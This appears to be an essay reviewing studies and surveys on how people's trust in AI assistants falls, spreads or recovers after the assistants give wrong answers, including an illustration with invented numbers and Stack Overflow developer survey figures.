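Dietvorst and colleagues asked participants for one decision after 10 or 15 forecasts, so their results can't show whether trust fell at the first error or gradually. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) followed people from one error to the next. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant and could change their answers. The assistant ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and the researchers told it which answer to argue for, whether or not that answer was right.

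In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. The table shows how often they switched to the assistant's answer when they had started with a different one.

| Assistant's record in the first four conversations | First conversation | Fourth conversation | Fifth conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 80% | 95% | 95% |
| Right half the time | 77% | 54% | 80% |
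| Always wrong | 56% | 35% | 61% |

Students gradually relied less on the bad assistants, but no single error made them stop. When the fifth question was one they had felt very unsure about, 61 percent still accepted the answer of an assistant that had been wrong on the first four. In a later experiment, the fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence. Only 21 percent then switched to the answer of an assistant that had always been wrong, compared with 67 percent for one that had always been right. People seem to use what they have learned about an assistant mainly when they feel confident in their own answer.

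Another of the experiments compared GPT-5 with human advisors, again with feedback. People accepted the AI's final answer 90 percent of the time if it had been right in all four earlier conversations, and 55 percent if it had been right in two. For human advisors, the figures were 51 and 45 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Errors reduced acceptance of the AI's answers much more than acceptance of a person's, as in 2015. But acceptance of the AI was so much higher without errors that two errors in four conversations only lowered it to about the level for human advisors.

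Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, measured what people believed as well as what they did. Their 240 participants worked with a simulated AI that was right 30 percent of the time on grammar, 60 percent on travel plans and 90 percent on questions about pictures. After each answer, participants learned whether the AI had been right and estimated the chance that its next answer would be right.

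The researchers compared these estimates with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence. If someone starts out believing that the AI is right with probability p, and holds that belief as firmly as if it came from S earlier answers, then after c correct answers and f wrong ones the estimate should be

(S × p + c) / (S + c + f)

If p is 80 percent and S is 10, one error should lower the estimate to about 73 percent. People adjusted their estimates in the right direction but on average only about half as far, which would leave them at about 76 percent here.

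That average combines two kinds of response. In *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), the same researchers reanalyzed the data and found that 67 percent of the estimates did not change at all after feedback. The rest moved nearly as far as Bayes' rule requires. Some of the unchanged estimates may reflect rounding or inattention, and looking only at the estimates that moved makes people seem more responsive than they are. Still, each person's trust may change in steps, with the average declining smoothly because people take those steps at different times.

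### Following wrong answers

The decline in Jones and colleagues' first experiment depended on the researchers telling people the right answers. In the second experiment, 128 students did the same task without this feedback. On the last question, they accepted the assistant's answer 90 percent of the time if it had always been right before, 88 percent if it had been right half the time and 89 percent if it had always been wrong. When the researchers later assigned people at random to get feedback or not, the 97 who talked to an assistant and got no feedback were no more willing to follow a good assistant than a bad one.

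The students did notice some of the errors. In the second experiment, the first conversation was always about a question they felt sure of. The assistant persuaded them 88 percent of the time when it argued for the true answer and 54 percent of the time when it argued for a false one. Afterward, they also rated the assistants that had made errors as being wrong more often. But rejecting a false answer on one question did not make them more careful on the next.

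Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call the habit of adopting AI output with little scrutiny "cognitive surrender". In three experiments with more than 1,300 people, they used puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong and secretly controlled whether the AI's answers were correct. In the first experiment, people with access to the AI were more accurate than people without it by 25 percentage points when the AI was right, and less accurate by 15 points when it was wrong. In another experiment, they paid people for correct answers and gave them feedback, but faulty AI answers still lowered accuracy.

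These results suggest that people would not easily switch to scrutinizing AI output. Someone who never learns that an answer was wrong has no reason to start checking, and people who do find out often keep relying on AI as before. People who use AI privately usually have no judge or opposing lawyer to check its output for mistakes, so widespread distrust would probably have to start with someone else publishing the errors.

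### From one task or system to another

Distrust partly carries over from one task to the next. Biswas and colleagues found that people who rated the AI 10 points lower at the end of one task started the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points lower. The fall from 80 to 76 percent in the example above would therefore lower the starting estimate for a different task by little more than a point.

Some carryover of distrust from one task to another is reasonable when the same system does both. There is less reason to distrust a different system, but Biswas and colleagues describe two studies in which people did. Richardson and colleagues found that people who had seen one algorithm perform badly became less willing to use unrelated ones, which they called a "one bad apple" effect. Manoli and colleagues found that when one AI behaved harmfully in a simulated task, people came to distrust AI in general,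 and they generalized more than they did when a person behaved harmfully. This second finding is the closest to wholesale distrust, but harmful behavior may provoke a stronger reaction than a wrong answer.

People's own accounts are more mixed. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) surveyed users about how AI systems' invented facts had affected their trust. About 49 percent reported no change, 20 percent a small loss and 31 percent a significant one. Many said their trust depended on the stakes, so they might accept an answer to a casual question but not to an important one. Some who reported a significant loss had not known that AI invents facts, and probably lost trust when they saw the survey's example. Learning that such errors exist seems to have affected their trust more than any mistake they had encountered themselves.

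### Whether trust comes back

Jones and colleagues did not test whether a bad assistant could regain people's trust by becoming reliable. Most evidence on recovery comes from studies of robots, which people may judge differently. In one task in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), a robot delivered construction materials. Average trust rose from 65 to 77 on a 100-point scale after a success and fell to 57 after a failure. It returned to 66 after the robot apologized and displayed a sad face. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), which had 38 participants, trust recovered almost fully when the robot explained the action that had damaged trust, but only partly when it gave no explanation.

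Both studies measured recovery within a single session, while the participants were still interacting with the robot. People who stop using an AI system don't see its later successes, so their distrust could last longer than that of people who keep using it and check the results.

### When everyone hears at once

The AI errors in these laboratory experiments are private, have minor consequences for participants, and happen to different people at different times. None of the experiments reproduces a large public failure that all users learn about on the same day.

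An example with invented numbers shows why it matters whether users notice errors at different times or all at once. Suppose users stop relying on an AI when they think it is right less than 75 percent of the time, and current users' estimates are spread evenly between 75 and 100 percent. Each user gives their estimate the weight of ten observed answers and revises it half as far as Bayes' rule requires. If every user saw one error, about 14 percent would stop. If only a tenth of users notice an error in a given week, about 1.4 percent stop that week, and correct answers keep raising other users' estimates. But if a public failure reaches everyone and counts for as much as five errors, 60 percent stop at once.

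Nobody knows how many single errors would affect trust as much as such news. People might ignore the news because their own results still look fine, as the students without feedback did. Or it might affect trust more than five errors would, particularly if it revealed a shared fault of the kind described earlier. In the data that Biswas and colleagues reanalyzed, people were more likely to change their estimate when a result was further from what they expected. A failure that surprised nearly everyone might therefore make many people change their minds at the same time, even if they usually ignore single errors.

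### Use and stated trust among programmers

Surveys cover a period of public AI errors, including the invented court cases that made news from 2023 onward. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site, surveys tens of thousands of programmers every year. The table combines figures from its *Developer Survey 2026*, its retrospective *A look back before we look forward* (2026) and The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping*.

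| Share of respondents | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI tools | 44% | 62% | 79% | no comparable figure |
| View AI tools favorably | over 70% | 72% | 60% | 62% |
| Trust the accuracy of the output | no figure | 43% | 33% | question changed |

The respondents choose to take part, so they may not represent all programmers. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) also notes that Stack Overflow changed its question in 2025, from whether people use AI to how often they use it. But a 17-point rise in use is probably too large for the new wording to explain.

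The survey doesn't follow the same people from year to year, so use could rise while trust fell without anyone changing their mind. If the trust figures apply to users, about 27 of every 100 programmers both used AI and trusted it in 2024, and about 26 did in 2025. Nearly all the growth in use would then have come from people who used AI without trusting it.

The 2026 survey helps explain why someone would do that. When Stack Overflow asked how far people trusted AI output at work, 48 percent said they trusted it when they could easily verify it. Only 7 percent trusted it for many tasks including important decisions, and 12 percent did not trust it for most tasks. Stack Overflow calls the 87 percent total for all answers expressing some trust a huge increase on 2025, but the 2025 question did not offer these conditional answers. *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* also reports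 that people who develop with AI mostly use it to write code in areas they know (67 percent) and to find bugs (61 percent). Only 20 percent use it to deploy or run live systems.

This makes sudden abandonment less likely among programmers. Many of them seem to use AI because they can test what it produces, so after bad news they would have reason to test more before they had reason to quit. They also already expect errors, so bad news would surprise them less. People who ask AI about a medical symptom or a contract usually can't test the answer, and a survey of programmers is weak evidence of what they would do.

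Rising use of AI tools is not reassuring by itself, because lending to structured investment vehicles also grew until just before the run. But those lenders apparently saw little risk, while more than a fifth of programmers in the 2026 survey viewed AI tools unfavorably.

Some of those programmers may use AI only because their employers expect it. Stack Overflow writes that everyone is under pressure to adopt it or be left behind. If so, their own distrust won't make them stop, but a company that lost confidence in a tool could withdraw it from all its staff in a day.
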